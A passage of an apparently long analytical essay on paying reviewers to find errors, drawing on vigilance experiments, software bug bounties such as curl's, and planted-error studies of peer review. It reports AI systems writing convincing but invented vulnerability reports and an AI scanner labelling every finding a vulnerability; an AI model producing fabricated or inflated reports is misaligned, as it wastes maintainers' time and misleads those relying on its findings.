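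The experiments were also small and short, and the researchers reported d' but not the criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht note another objection to tasks of this type, that people may fail because they can't stop themselves from pressing a key they have pressed for nine pictures out of ten. A proof reviewer has the opposite habit, since passing a step takes no action.

A per-error bounty resembles the version with small losses. Each error pays the same whenever the reviewer finds it, and the amount the reviewer can still earn shrinks as fewer unread pages remain. On this evidence, a bounty would raise detection throughout the session but would not stop the decline.

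Other studies of reward and sustained attention have produced conflicting results on whether money helps. In *An evidence accumulation model of motivational and developmental influences over sustained attention*, Ritz, DeGutis and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Incentives affected the noise but not the threshold, which is closer to a change in sensitivity than in criterion. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, money improved accuracy and speed only when people's vigilance was low, as one would expect if tired people had attention to spare. But in his doctoral research, Robison (2018) offered participants either money or early release from the experiment, and neither improved their performance, although those who could leave early said they felt more alert and their minds wandered less.

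### Losses and gains

Esterman and colleagues took money away for mistakes instead of paying for correct answers, and people generally dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, Massar, Pu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people also work harder to avoid a loss than to earn a gain. Thirty students watched a screen for ten minutes at a time and pressed a button as soon as a counter started running. In one session, they earned 10 cents for each response faster than their own median in an unpaid session. In another, they received $8 in advance and lost 10 cents for each slower response.

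Students responded faster under both schemes than without pay, and equally fast under the two. They beat their median on 59.9% of trials when they could gain money and on 60.1% when they could lose it. Their pupils, which widen with effort, were also equally wide under both. Responses slowed over the ten minutes at about the same rate in paid and unpaid sessions. A second experiment, with 30 other students and the two kinds of trial mixed together, gave the same results.

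These two experiments measured only speed, and the counter was impossible to mistake for anything else, so they can't show whether losses and gains affect d' or the criterion differently. In a third experiment, on remembering letters, losses did improve performance, but only at the hardest level.

The students did respond to losses when choosing how long to work. In a separate task, they chose between working for one minute and working for 5 to 30 minutes. They were more willing to choose the longer session when the shorter one meant losing part of a $10 payment than when the longer one earned more, although the final amounts were the same. A client who pays in advance and deducts money might therefore persuade reviewers to accept longer sessions, but has little reason to expect better work during them.

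### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, dangerous items in baggage and tumours in medical images (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

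Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, reports all the numbers needed to see what changes when targets become rarer. The 97 students analyzed looked for tools, such as hammers or saws, among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They knew how common tools would be in each block and learned after every picture whether they were right. The table covers the session in which nobody filmed them. The last column gives the criterion that would have produced the most correct answers, calculated with the formula for the optimal criterion with equal payoffs.

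| Pictures with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d' | c | Most accurate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

As tools became rarer, misses rose fivefold. A small but statistically significant drop in d' between 50% and 2% explained a little of the rise, and a shift in criterion explained almost all the rest. The students moved their criterion by 1.05 between the most and least common tools, close to the 1.13 that would have maximized their accuracy. The people judging dots and stripes in earlier experiments fell further short of the ideal shift, perhaps because most of them had no feedback or faced a much harder judgement.

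The students were therefore making sensible decisions if they only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible. In 500 pictures containing 10 tools in total, they missed about 3.3 tools and raised about 0.6 false alarms, or about 4 mistakes in all. Had they kept the criterion they used when tools were common, they would have missed only 0.6 tools but raised about 14 false alarms. Missing more of the rare targets is the worse policy only if one miss does more harm than about five false alarms, as it surely does when the target is a bomb.

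A reviewer who only wants to be right about each step will likewise miss a larger share of the errors as errors get rarer. When 2% of steps are wrong, the bounty would have to be 49 times the penalty to bring this reviewer back to a neutral criterion.

People may also stop looking sooner when errors are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity changes two thresholds, one for deciding that a suspicious item is the target and one for giving up the search. Pay that lowered the first threshold would produce more flags from the same reading, while pay that raised the second would make people read for longer. However, forcing people to slow down did little to reduce misses.

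Some misses happen because people who have pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row press it again by mistake. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff eliminated the increase in misses when targets are rare by letting people correct their last answer, but this option made only a marginal difference in harder tasks.

### What feedback does

In a July 2026 meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition in which 1% to 30% of the displays had a target and one in which 40% to 60% did. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tasks.

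Observers used a more conservative criterion when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations lower, and the interval, from −0.11 to 0.37, includes zero. The criterion shifted by an extra 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

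Telling people after every answer whether they were right increased the criterion shift by 0.97 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 1.86, p = 0.034). Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly hear "correct" after answering "absent" learn how rare the targets are and become even more willing to say "absent". A summary after each block made no detectable difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication.

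The criterion shift is probably smaller than estimated. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Without feedback, people can move the other way. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one at a time into categories, and when items of one category became rarer, people began to count borderline cases as belonging to it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. Lyu and colleagues later showed that people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. In searches for road hazards and abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed the conservative shift but did not reliably produce a liberal one.

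This could matter for nitpicks. A reviewer who sees mostly excellent documents and never learns which complaints were justified might start to treat awkward notation as an error, much as Levari's participants stretched their categories. Under a bounty, the reviewer learns whether each flag was accepted, but not whether the steps they left unflagged were sound. None of the experiments in the meta-analysis was designed to test that kind of feedback. Rejected flags would probably make reviewers more cautious about flagging, and reviewers who never hear about missed errors would probably not realize that they had become too cautious.

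In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues put a short run of 40 pictures with frequent targets and feedback before each long run of 200 with rare targets and no feedback. People kept the more neutral criterion from the short run and missed fewer targets in the long one, which is one reason to plant errors in work that contains few.

### Paying more for the rare target

A client can offset the effect of rarity on the criterion by paying more for finding rare items. Massar and colleagues did this in their letter-memory experiment, where a quarter of the letters were targets. They paid 6 cents for a correct answer on a target and 2 cents for any other correct answer, so the 3:1 payoff cancelled the 1:3 odds.

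In 2009, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona had people do a visual search for a rare line at a different angle from the others, and varied the payoffs without changing the pictures. Rewarding correct answers and penalising misses reduced the low-prevalence effect, and large enough rewards for detection restored performance on rare targets. These payoffs should lower the criterion, which would be enough to produce the results without any change in d'.

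Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, point out that two later studies, by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist, contradict that result. In their own experiments, Hadjipanayi and colleagues had participants search for three household objects at once, such as a kettle, a helmet and a radio. Half of the displays contained one of the three. In those displays, the target was the most common object 70% of the time, the middle one 20% and the rarest 10%, so the rarest object appeared in 5% of all displays.

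In one experiment, 36 people recruited online earned 1 point for finding the most common object, 2 for the next most common and 7 for the rarest, if they answered correctly within a second. In another, 36 different people earned 2 points for any of them. Points were tickets in a lottery with three £25 prizes. Under the unequal payments, the expected reward was 0.7 points for looking for either the rarest object (10% of 7 points) or the most common (70% of 1 point).

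People still found the most common object fastest and missed it least often under both schemes. The gap between the most common and rarest objects was smaller when finding the rarest paid more, in speed (p = 0.015) and in misses (p = 0.019), but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results. As with dots and stripes, people seem to respond more to how often something occurs than to how much finding it pays.

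Hadjipanayi and colleagues analysed speed and misses, not d' or the criterion. Separate values for each object would be hard to calculate from their design because, on most trials, someone who wrongly answered "present" did not have to show which object they thought they had seen. Nobody could tell whether the high reward had led them to imagine kettles or helmets. A client who pays $100 for a serious error and $5 for a minor one should record which kind the reviewer claimed to have found for every flag, including rejected ones.

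### Praise, pledges and cameras

Kunar and colleagues tried to reduce misses without financial incentives. In five experiments, volunteers with no medical training each judged 500 pictures, only 20 of which contained a target. In the third experiment, people looked for a T among Ls. In the other four, the pictures were mammograms, some with a cancer added. Each condition had 20 participants.

| What the researchers did | Misses | False alarms | d' | Criterion |
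|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told people falsely that they missed about 40% of cancers, when most people miss 20% | Fell | Rose | No clear change | More liberal |
| Told people falsely that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average | No clear change | Rose | No clear change | More liberal |
| Had people sign a pledge to do their best (letters) | Fell | No clear change | Rose | No clear change |
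| Had people sign the same pledge (mammograms) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Had people read a passage on how the research could save lives | Fell | No clear change | No clear change | More liberal |

In the first experiment, another group heard that they were doing better than average. They said they felt more motivated than the others, but they performed no differently from people who heard nothing. Those who thought they were doing badly took longer to decide that a picture had no cancer, but their d' did not rise. They reported more tissue as cancerous, including more healthy tissue.

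Discouraging both kinds of mistake at once can backfire. In the second experiment, people who heard that they made too many false alarms as well as too many misses raised more false alarms than the control group and did not miss significantly fewer cancers.

Only the pledge in the letter search clearly raised d'. That result deserves some caution because false alarms were close to zero, which makes sensitivity hard to separate from criterion, and because the same pledge had no effect with mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suspect that medical images already motivate people, so a pledge adds little. If so, a pledge would probably also add little for a mathematician who already cares whether a theorem is true.

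With 20 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Finding no clear change in d' therefore doesn't rule out a moderate improvement. The evidence for a criterion shift in the last experiment is also weak (p = 0.04).

Miyazaki's other session tested the effect of being watched. Two video cameras recorded each student, and the experimenter told the students that a stranger would analyse the recordings. They missed slightly fewer tools when filmed (30.7% instead of 33.4% when 2% of pictures had one), while false alarms did not change significantly. Their criterion became slightly more liberal (c fell from 1.24 to 1.19), and d' rose from 3.45 to 3.54.

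Miyazaki attributes the improvement to the criterion because, across all three levels of prevalence, the change in criterion was statistically significant (p = 0.035) and the change in d' was not (p = 0.068). Those p-values are too close to support the distinction. Being filmed may have changed both slightly. Filming reduced the miss rate by less than 3 percentage points, whereas rarity had raised it by 27.

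### From pictures to proofs

No one in these experiments had to check an argument. Kunar and colleagues chose cancers that an untrained person could easily recognise when looking straight at them, and a hammer among pieces of fruit is even easier to recognise. People who missed such targets had probably not looked in the right place or had answered too hastily. A mathematician, by contrast, can study a false step for an hour and still believe it. We can therefore learn something from the picture tasks about when reviewers stop looking and how readily they report a doubt, but very little about whether they can recognise a subtle error.

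The shift towards a conservative criterion is the finding most likely to carry over to other review tasks, because it follows from the odds of an error, whatever the material, and also appears in professionals. Evans and colleagues found that expert mammographers missed more cancers in a real clinic when cancers were rare, and Wolfe and colleagues found the same effect in newly trained airport security officers screening simulated baggage.

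The decline over a session is less certain to carry over to reviewing reports. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggesting that the decline may not occur when specialists read mammograms in clinical practice. A reviewer of a report can also take a break, go back a page or leave a hard section until the next morning, whereas the experiment's images of mountains and cities kept appearing every 0.8 seconds.

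Errors can also be rare among the steps of a proof even when most proofs contain one. In the First Proof sample, 13 of the 16 proofs were faulty, but they averaged fewer than two errors each. A reviewer who expects most proofs to fail has good reason to keep searching one that has looked sound so far, but little reason to doubt any particular step. In the picture experiments, each picture needed a single answer, so a rare target made people less inclined both to keep looking and to say that they had found something. With proofs like these, only the reluctance to report an error would be strong until the reviewer finds the first one. After that, a reviewer who earns a flat fee for a verdict on the whole proof can stop reading, but one who earns a bounty for each error still has a reason to go on.

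## What software bug bounties show

Anyone can join a software bug bounty, look for as long as they like and send whatever they think will earn money, whereas in the experiments on pay and watchfulness a researcher recruited the reviewers and chose what they would check. The records of these programmes therefore show who takes part when finding errors earns money, and what they send when reporting takes almost no effort.

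### From report to payment

A company that offers a bounty first publishes its scope, meaning the products it wants outsiders to test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. The scope is part of what Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) call the programme's rules of engagement. An outsider who finds a possible vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, sends a report. Reviewers at the company check it, which security teams call triage. If they confirm the flaw, engineers fix it and the company pays, usually more for a more severe flaw. According to *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), companies pay only the first person to file a valid report of a given flaw. Smaller companies often run their programmes on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

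On HackerOne, reviewers close each report with a label. "Resolved" means they confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it, and "Not Applicable" means the report showed no valid problem. Other labels mark spam and duplicates of earlier reports. "Informative" covers reports that contain something useful but need no security action, including real flaws that reviewers consider too minor, which are called nitpicks here.

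Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 86% of which reviewers had accepted. This is far above the share that programmes accept in practice, presumably because companies seldom publish the reports they reject. HackerOne said in 2015 that, before it introduced any quality controls, 14% of the reports on its platform were resolved.

### What larger rewards bought at Google

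In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme by up to 200% for the flaws with the greatest impact. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). They counted each vulnerability once, however many reports it received.

Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after it raised its rewards, an increase of roughly 37%, but Wang and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total. The evidence was stronger for high-value flaws. Some of the extra ones came from veteran researchers who shifted to the better-paid targets. Others came from a few highly productive newcomers, although the total number of newcomers did not rise.

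The study doesn't measure false alarms, because Wang and colleagues analysed only reports that led to confirmed vulnerabilities. The higher rewards may also have brought in many more worthless reports. The researchers ended their main analysis in December 2024, partly because AI tools for writing bug reports spread in 2025 and would have made the comparison less clear.

### The cost of sending a report

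The earlier formula for the reporting threshold assumed that a flag costs nothing to file. A bug report takes time, because the reporter has to describe the flaw, build a demonstration and answer questions. Let b be the bounty, s the cost of preparing and sending the report, and q the chance that the company accepts it. The reporter gains q × b − s on average, so a report is worth sending when

q > s/b

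The submission cost applies to good reports as well as bad ones, so it is equivalent to a bounty of b − s for a good report and a penalty of s for a bad one. Putting those amounts into the earlier formula also gives s/b.

Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a report takes an hour that the reporter values at $50. The report is worth sending if its chance of acceptance exceeds 10%. If an AI system writes the report and the reporter's cost falls to $1, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

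The chance of acceptance is lower than the chance that the flaw is real, because someone else may have reported it already. If the risk of that is 30%, a reporter needs to be about 14% sure the flaw is real to meet the 10% threshold. Rejecting duplicates also gives reporters a reason to submit a suspicion before checking it, in case someone else reports it first.

Suppose a reporter has a list of 1,000 places in a program that might be vulnerable. Twenty of them are, and the reporter's d' is 2. The table shows what the reporter would send at each reporting cost, and how this changes the confirmed share, if the company always judged correctly and nobody else had reported the same flaws.

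| | A report costs $50 | A report costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | 10% | 0.2% |
| Reports sent | 43 | 572 |
| Real vulnerabilities among them | 11 | 20 |
| Confirmed share | 26% | 3% |
| Reporter's earnings after costs | $3,460 | $9,270 |

The reporter has the same skill and wish to earn money in both columns. The confirmed share falls from 26% to 3% only because sending a doubtful report now takes little effort. The company gets nine more real vulnerabilities and about 520 more false reports, and it has to read them all.

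Cheap reports also attract people who could not have taken part before. Someone who doesn't understand the program can ask an AI system to find a vulnerability and send whatever comes back. If one such report in a hundred is right and earns a $500 bounty, the sender gains an average of $4 per report when each costs $1 to produce, and loses $45 when each costs $50.

### The curl bounty

The best-documented programme of this kind belonged to curl, an open-source program and code library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and for most of the programme's life an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards. The rewards were roughly $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. By the time it closed,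 the programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

After five and a half years he was calling the bounty an undisputed success. The team had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%, as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs that didn't affect security, and 311 described no bug at all. Many of the bad reports came from people who had run an automated scanner over the code or the website, and the team could usually dismiss them in a few minutes. Most of the good reports came from a small group, with five people receiving 44 of the 69 payments.

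In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. By July, about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, meaning reports that an AI system had largely made up. Other reports were also getting worse, and he suspected that AI had misled their authors too. Such reports take a long time to check because they are long and look competent. Each one occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. Even with three people spending half an hour each, the team spent about 10 hours per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and about 30 hours when 5% were.

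The curl project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026. In its new policy document, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. The submission-cost model does not require bad faith, and Stenberg had written the previous summer that many of the reporters seemed sincerely to believe they were helping.

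Reports became rarer within two weeks, although some slop still arrived, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. By the end of the month the flood had largely stopped. But curl had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub on the day it stopped paying. It found GitHub's reporting system inadequate, partly because the team could not publish the reports it rejected. Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the project would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment.

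Volume then reached a new high. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost every report showed signs of AI assistance, but invented vulnerabilities had practically disappeared. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) puts the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and describes a team struggling to keep up with reports it could not dismiss.

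The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and several other open-source projects took a similar break. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- or medium-severity problems in public, where outsiders can help assess them, and has kept only the more serious ones private.

In early November the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, a service the AI company Anthropic uses to scan open-source code. The project was not offering a bounty. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team judged 5 of the findings to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs, and that the patch proposed for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

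The table compares the batch with earlier reports. The 2026 figure for reports that described no bug is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures.

| | 2019 to 2024 (477 reports) | 2025 | 2026, before the batch | November 2026 batch (45 findings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did curl pay? | Yes | Yes | Not after January | No |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15% | Under 5% | 15–16% | 11% |
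| Ordinary bugs | 19% | No figure | About 43% | 80% |
| Not a bug | 65% | No figure | About 41% | 9% |

Curl confirmed nearly the same share of reports in the early years as in 2026, but the rejected reports had changed. About 35% of the early reports identified a real bug in curl, compared with nearly 60% in 2026 and 91% in the November batch. Most of the rejected early reports were false alarms, while most of the scanner's rejected reports were nitpicks. If curl had still paid $500 for each low-severity vulnerability, the November batch would have cost it $2,500, or $20,500 if it had paid the same for every real bug.

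The curl team had also become stricter. It now treats far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs more often than it used to, so an adjudicator using its old criterion would probably have confirmed more than 11% of the batch.

### Did ending the payments help?

The fall in reports during February is weak evidence that payment had caused the earlier surge, because payment and platform changed on the same day. Stenberg also wondered whether the people sending slop hadn't found the new address yet.

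Curl's bounty had existed since 2019, so its introduction can't explain why the confirmed share collapsed in 2025. A drop in the effort needed to write a report can, since the threshold s/b falls when s falls, even if b stays the same. But reports became easier to write for every programme. In HackerOne's figures for the last year of curl's bounty, report volume at other open-source programmes that paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. If a bounty and easily produced AI text were enough to cause a flood of reports, those projects should have had one too.

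Stenberg leaves the reason open. Curl may be an obvious target for beginners because it is famous. Another possible reason is that curl is written in C, which allows memory errors that Ruby mostly prevents. Six of the 21 slop reports he listed in 2025 have a buffer overflow, a classic C error, in the title, and an AI system was presumably trained on enough descriptions of buffer overflows to write a convincing false one. Neither explanation has been tested.

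The recovery after March is better evidence of what payment does, because the submission-cost model makes a prediction about it. If the reporter in the example still values the credit for a confirmed find at $20 without a bounty, and a report costs $1, the threshold for reporting rises from 0.2% to 5%. The reporter then sends 83 reports instead of 572, and the confirmed share rises from 3% to 17%, much as it did at curl. But the number of real vulnerabilities reported falls from 20 to 14, because the reporter drops some correct suspicions along with the wrong ones.

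At curl, the number of real vulnerabilities found went up. The bounty added 14 confirmed vulnerabilities between late 2024 and January 2026, about one a month. In 2026 the project was on course to publish 30 in less than half a year, about five a month. Ending a payment cannot by itself make people find more, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, and the obvious candidate is better AI tools. When someone asked why quality had changed so suddenly, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that the project had changed nothing and the tools had changed.

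Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether maintainers of other projects saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Ruby, said yes. Ruby was still paying bounties when HackerOne compared the programmes, which suggests that reports improved whether or not a project had dropped its bounty. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed no change had less reason to answer.

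Ending the payments may still have helped by keeping away people who would have sent junk for money, though no comparison can show how many. The case does show that skilled reporters needed the money less than one might have feared. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since the change.

Besides money, a confirmed vulnerability brings reporters rewards such as public credit and an entry in the CVE list, the international register of known vulnerabilities. In February one reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that handles such disputes, because curl had refused an entry for a problem it did not consider a vulnerability. A project that stops paying therefore lowers b, but not to zero, and if reporting takes almost no effort, even a small b can make a weak report worth sending.

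### Severity inflation

Paying by severity gives reporters a second way to earn more from the same finding, which is to argue for a higher rating. At curl's old rates, moving a flaw from low to medium raised the reward by about $2,000. A reporter who succeeded one time in ten would gain an average of $200 per attempt, for perhaps half an hour of correspondence. Exaggeration carried no penalty, so reporters had no reason to understate severity.

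Stenberg's experience fits this. He says it is normal for a reporter to rate a problem several degrees worse than the security team does. Agreeing on a rating can take a lot of argument, and sometimes the team sets one over the reporter's objections. Of the 73 vulnerabilities the team had confirmed by late 2024, only three were high severity and none was critical. He says reporters almost never understate a problem, so he sees little risk in asking people to file minor ones in public.

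Money is only part of the cause. OSS Scanner could not earn a bounty, yet it reported all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. The team agreed with four of the low ratings, confirmed the medium-rated vulnerability but lowered its rating to low, and rejected the other 40 findings. A scanner built to look for vulnerabilities will tend to call what it finds a vulnerability, and human security researchers may do the same for similar reasons.

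Neither curl nor Google bases its rewards on the rating a reporter claims. Google publishes a maximum reward for each kind of flaw, and its reviewers decide the final amount, which they can reduce for a poor report or a flaw that is hard to exploit. Under such rules, exaggerated claims take up reviewers' time more than they increase payouts.

Reporters also dispute how their reports are classified. On HackerOne, a "Not Applicable" verdict lowers the reporter's reputation score and an "Informative" verdict doesn't, and some of curl's reporters argued for the milder verdict. When a penalty depends on which category an adjudicator chooses, the person facing it has a reason to dispute that choice.

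### Why reporters don't check their own reports

Invalid reports were a problem long before AI could write them. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite invalid-report rates of 34.5% for Bugcrowd's public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015, and 54% for HackerOne before it took action against them. They built a mathematical model to explain the problem and compare remedies.

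In the model, a hacker spends time t looking for possible flaws and time v checking them. The search turns up D(t) possible flaws, of which a fraction Φ is real, and checking settles I(v) of them for certain. The hacker reports everything except the possible flaws that checking has ruled out, which gives

valid reports = Φ × D(t)

invalid reports = (1 − Φ) × [D(t) − I(v)]

If each valid report earns b and each unit of time is worth W to the hacker, the hacker's gain is

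b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Checking time v appears only in the last term, where it lowers the hacker's payoff, so the hacker does best with v = 0 however large the bounty b is. Raising b makes people search for longer, which increases both valid and invalid reports. This matches the earlier result for a reviewer of the 40-step document, who gained nothing from closer reading when false alarms carried no penalty.

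Laszka and colleagues then compare three policies. A programme can admit only people whose past reports were valid often enough, cap the number of reports each person may send, or deduct an amount for each invalid report. They call the deduction a validation reward because it makes checking worthwhile.

They give a numerical example in which 20% of possible flaws are real, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, and reading any report costs it 1. With no policy, the company's best bounty is 2.07. Applying their formulas at that bounty, each hacker sends 0.28 valid reports and 1.14 invalid ones per period, and the company gains 0.83. Deducting about 0.17 per invalid report, or 8% of the bounty, is enough to make the hacker check everything. Invalid reports then disappear, and valid ones fall to 0.20 because checking takes time away from searching, but the company's gain rises to 1.41.

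The table shows how much each policy can increase the company's gain over the best result without a policy. In the last column, half of the hacker types are much worse at checking than the other half.

| Policy | Hackers all alike | Good and poor checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The cap does worst, and it must be set carefully because a slightly tight cap suppresses valid reports and a loose one has no effect. The deduction does best when hackers differ in skill, since each can check as much as their skill makes worthwhile. If the bounty is very low, any of the policies can drive hackers away. The example's numbers are invented, so the percentages illustrate qualitative differences between the policies but don't predict results for a real programme. In *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty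 Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery*, Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017) later added misallocated effort to misaligned incentives as a reason why large programmes are hard to run.

### What the platforms tried

HackerOne adopted versions of the accuracy rule and the cap. It first introduced a reputation score, which depends on how many of a person's past reports were valid, and three months later began limiting how many reports people with low scores could send. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* gives the results for 2015. The middle column covers reports that companies chose not to act on and duplicates of real flaws, and the last covers the rest.

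| | Resolved | Duplicate or "won't fix" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either measure | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| With reputation scores | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| With reputation scores and rate limits | 23% | 41% | 36% |

The scores seem to have had more effect than the limits. But HackerOne had no comparison group and was growing quickly at the time, so other changes may have contributed. HackerOne also gives shares rather than numbers of reports, so the table can't show whether the measures turned away any valid ones.

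The loss of valid reports was probably small. The top tenth of researchers by reputation found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities, while the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. Shutting out the bottom half would have removed those invalid reports and at most 20% of the valid ones. Programmes open only to invited researchers with high scores did much better than public ones. In the invited programmes, 85% of reports were resolved, duplicates of real flaws or marked "won't fix", compared with 53% in public programmes.

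By 2016 the share of invalid reports had fallen to 28%, and 10% of hackers were sending half of the invalid ones. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes the next step, letting each company set a minimum score for reporters. People below the minimum could send a few trial reports, so a newcomer could still report an important finding.

The mapping company Mapbox used the strict setting, along with a clearer programme page and standard replies. In its second year, the share of its reports that were valid rose from 11% to 15%, while the total number of reports fell by 97, according to a customer story published by HackerOne (2018). The number of valid reports rose only if Mapbox had received more than about 360 reports in the first year, and otherwise it fell.

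Reputation scores work only on people who want to keep them. Stenberg found that the threat of a lower score mildly deterred experienced members of HackerOne, but a beginner could open a new account the following week. This loophole mattered less in 2015, when someone still had to write a new report for each new account. Once accounts and reports both took almost no effort to create, senders lost little from a bad score or a ban.

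Many people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. A $10 fee would raise the threshold in the earlier example from 0.2% to 2.2%. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create work for the team, and because it would keep out some people with real findings.

A researcher's reputation score can also influence the adjudicator. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues paired reports that described nearly the same kind of flaw in similar words but had received different verdicts, and found that researchers with high reputations tended to get the better verdict. Adjudicators may reasonably trust someone with a good record when the evidence is unclear, but each lenient verdict then raises that person's score, which makes further lenient verdicts more likely. This may explain part of the gap between HackerOne's top researchers and the rest.

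Some companies may hope to use AI to filter the reports that AI has made easier to write. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues gave language models the text of HackerOne reports and asked which were invalid. GPT-5 caught 27.5% of the invalid reports and wrongly rejected 8.8% of the valid ones, for a d' of 0.76. DeepSeek caught 43.9% and wrongly rejected 15.4%, for a d' of 0.87, so it caught more mainly because it rejected more readily. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained on about 8,000 past verdicts, caught 42.5% and wrongly rejected 4.4%, for a d' of 1.52. The general models did better at spotting invalid reports when given a list of typical reasons for rejection, but the researchers tried this on only one kind of flaw.

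Even the trained model would have been of limited use to curl in 2025. From 100 reports containing 5 real vulnerabilities, it would have forwarded nearly all 5 and about 55 of the other 95. The team would have read 59 reports instead of 100, and about 8% of them would have been real.

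## Paid error checks of research papers

Unlike curl's maintainers, who had to read whatever strangers sent them, scientific journal editors choose their reviewers, who usually work unpaid and send one report each. Several journal experiments have measured how many errors such reviewers catch, which gives a baseline for schemes that pay people to find errors in research.

### What unpaid reviewers catch

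In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a general medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

Some reviewers knew who had written the paper and others did not, and one group didn't know it was taking part in a study. Neither difference significantly affected the number of errors found. But reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.3 to 1.0).

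A larger trial at the same journal also tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed reviews by 607 people who had been randomly assigned to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught package or no training. All received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the major errors.

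Reviewers differed a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 major errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore more skilled than others, more willing to criticise, or both.

Reviewers also found some errors more often than others. They most often found biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers had allocated patients to treatments unfairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had found it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Adding reviewers helps less than one would hope because they tend to find the same conspicuous errors. Three reviewers who each caught 29% of the errors independently would together catch 64%, but three who tend to miss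 the same errors will catch fewer.

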